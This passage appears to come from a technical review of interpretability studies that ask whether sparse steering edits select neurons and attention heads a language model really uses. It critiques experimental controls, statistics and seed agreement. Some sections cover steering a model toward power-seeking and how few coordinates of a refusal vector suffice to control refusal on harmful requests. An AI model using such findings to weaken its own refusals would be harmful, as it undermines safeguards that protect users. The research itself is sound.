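The chain is correct for the whole layer if H includes every token position, because all information from the prompt has to pass through it. But this is true of any behaviour and any edit, so it cannot show which neurons matter. The chain does not hold for a subset of neurons, because information also flows through the others. Doan and colleagues extend the formula to a mask by assuming that the mask contains every neuron that carries the behaviour, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

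Their experimental evidence comes from applying a power-seeking edit at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B and measuring how much each neuron changed at layer 16. The mask covered 1,092 of 4,096 neurons (26.7%), and they report that these neurons captured 94.3% of the change, compared with 51.2% for a random subset of the same size. Changes were 2.2 times as large inside the mask, which included 49 of the 50 neurons that changed most.

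Much of this is expected from an edit at layer 15, because layer 16 adds its output to the residual stream and the shift carries over in the same neurons. Suppose an edit adds (2, 0, 0, 0) to four neurons, and the next layer responds by adding (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The total change is (2.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and 88% of it is in the first neuron. Editing any randomly chosen neuron would give a similar result. The experiment's random subset does not test this, because the model was still steered with the learned mask. A proper control would apply an edit of the same size through a random mask, then measure both the change at layer 16 and the effect on power-seeking.

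The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the average changes. The average absolute change was 0.0381 inside the mask and 0.0174 over all neurons. Since the mask covers 26.7% of neurons, it contains 0.267 × 0.0381 / 0.0174, or about 58%, of the total absolute change. The 94.3% may be a ratio of vector lengths, which would explain the random subset's 51.2%, since the square root of 0.267 is 0.517. This measure makes even a random subset seem to contain nearly twice its share of the change. If 58% of the absolute change was inside the mask, the other 42% had already spread to unedited neurons after a single layer.

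### Similar goals, similar edits

If the choice of neurons were entirely arbitrary, we would not expect edits for related concepts to resemble each other. Ernst and colleagues tested this for DSI, using 256-neuron edits that had successfully steered Gemma 2 9B towards 150 concepts. For each pair of edits, they divided the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. Two edits that share 128 neurons, for example, score 128/384, or one third. They then used these scores to cluster the concepts.

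Ernst and colleagues grouped 135 of the 150 concepts into 26 clusters. One combines scientific testing, semiconductors, particle physics and biochemistry, and another combines legal terms, court orders and political concepts. Others are less coherent, including the largest, which contains real estate, past-tense verbs, security and winning competitions. The number of concepts in clusters is weak evidence by itself, because the settings they chose favour many small clusters. The better evidence is that most clusters make sense, although they judged this by reading the labels and did not compare the clusters with random ones.

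The clusters show that DSI's selection is not arbitrary, but not that the model uses the selected neurons to represent these concepts, because related concepts also have similar training texts. Two sets of texts about law share many words, so a method that picks neurons for their effect on those words should pick overlapping sets of neurons.

The 81 neurons that appear in more than 80% of the edits are even less specific to any concept. Two random sets of 256 neurons would share fewer than one on average. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these 81 neurons support a shared process for expressing concepts in text, which fits their finding that most selected neurons are in the middle-to-late and late layers. But some of the 81 may instead make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses that contained a concept and Gemma wrote the others. Repeating the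 experiment with both kinds of response from the same model would test this.

LinEAS also selected similar layers for the five concepts that Rodríguez and colleagues combined in pairs, and they conclude that some layers are crucial whatever the concept. However, the selected layers depended on the penalty. The edits concentrated at positions 14 to 16 when they were sparse within each layer, but at positions 5, 8 and 9 when they changed most neurons in the selected layers. If the selected layers were where the model represents these concepts, changing the penalty should not shift the selection so far. The loss may also favour some layers regardless of the concept, because an earlier edit can reduce the mismatch in more of the later layers.

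In a separate test, Rodríguez and colleagues trained edits for 94 words on Gemma2-2B. They then compared the similarity of the edits with human similarity ratings for 83 pairs of these words, taken from the MEN dataset. Words that people considered similar tended to have similar edits, and a moderate sparsity penalty strengthened the correlation. The best penalty was ten times as strong for the shifts as for the scales. They found both penalties using the same 83 pairs on which they measured the correlation, so some of the improvement may be luck.

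This result suggests that the penalty removes noise and keeps what is specific to a word. But LinEAS matches activations, so similar words should give similar edits even if the model could write about them without the edited neurons.

### Random sets of the same size

Replacing the selected parts with random ones is a more direct test, but the results so far are mixed. AUSteer lost most of its gain with random neurons, while LoFiT kept most of its gain with random heads. Zhang's chosen sites worked on new questions only after refitting, and refitting also helped random sites.

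For refusal, how much the choice of coordinates matters depends on how many are kept. Cheng and colleagues removed coordinates from steering vectors and measured how well the rest still controlled refusal. The vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 40% of their coordinates at random, or about 80% when the smallest were removed first. Selecting coordinates by gradient clearly did better than both methods only when more than 80% were removed. In the most extreme case, a vector for Llama 3.2 3B reduced to 9 of its 3,072 coordinates lost only about 5% of its success rate on a new set of harmful requests.

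A set containing a third of the neurons can therefore work well without being special, and CAS-BiPO's masks are roughly this large. DSI's 64 neurons are a much smaller share of the candidates, so comparing them with random sets would be more informative.

Researchers can also steer with everything except the selected parts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28–48% of the components earlier in the model reproduced 88–101% of a refusal vector's effect. The remaining components mostly failed to produce refusals even though there were more of them, so the size of the selected set cannot explain its success.

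### Agreement between training runs

If training picks arbitrarily among equally good sets of parts, different random seeds should select different sets. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method multiplied each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to make correct text more likely. Because the gates can only weaken heads, the method tests what the model already uses, not what an added shift could make it do.

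The gates are first trained without a penalty, then trained further in two separate runs from that point, one with a small push towards open gates and the other with a small push towards closed ones. A head counts as helpful if its gate stays open despite the push to close, and as harmful if it stays closed despite the push to open. If the gate follows the push both times, the head is irrelevant to the task. The table shows the share of heads that counted as helpful over ten seeds, with ranges across the four models.

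| Task | Average | In every run | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 26% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 27% | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Maths | 53% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

If the runs agreed perfectly, all three figures in a row would be the same. If each syntax run had picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% of all heads would have appeared in at least one run and almost none in every run. The results are closer to random choice than to perfect agreement, although the maths runs agreed more. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

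LoFiT, by contrast, picked mostly the same heads when run with a different seed. It keeps the heads with the largest learned scaling. Nam and colleagues push every gate towards fully open or fully closed, which may force a choice between interchangeable heads. JoLA also closes gates during training, so a single run may find only one of several workable sets.

Different training methods can still produce edits that partly overlap. Cheng and colleagues compared a mean difference with two trained refusal vectors for the same layer. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction. But the coordinates that mattered most overlapped far more than expected by chance. Parts that recur across methods or seeds are better candidates for an explanation than all the parts selected in one run.

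### Removing the parts from an unedited model

Agreement still does not show that the model uses the parts in normal operation. To find out, researchers have to disable them without steering and see whether the behaviour weakens. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement and found that disabling the selected neurons weakened the behaviour.

Nam and colleagues went further and tested removal on a task left out of training. They trained gates on five short-answer tasks to stop a model from working out the task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions. On a sixth task, accuracy with examples dropped to zero, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal. But when the sixth task was forming plurals, accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%.

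A removal test can miss parts that the model uses. If two heads supply the same information and later layers need only one of them, disabling either alone has no effect. Disabling both would reveal their role, but a single training run may have selected only one.

DSI would suit such a test well, though Ernst and colleagues do not report one. Their models can do many of the tasks when the prompt contains ten solved examples. On those prompts, one could set the 64 selected neurons to their average values on prompts without examples, and do the same with 64 random neurons from the same layers. If accuracy fell much further with the selected neurons, that would be good evidence that the model uses them. If accuracy did not fall, one could simultaneously disable the sets that DSI selects from several starting points, to check whether other neurons had compensated.
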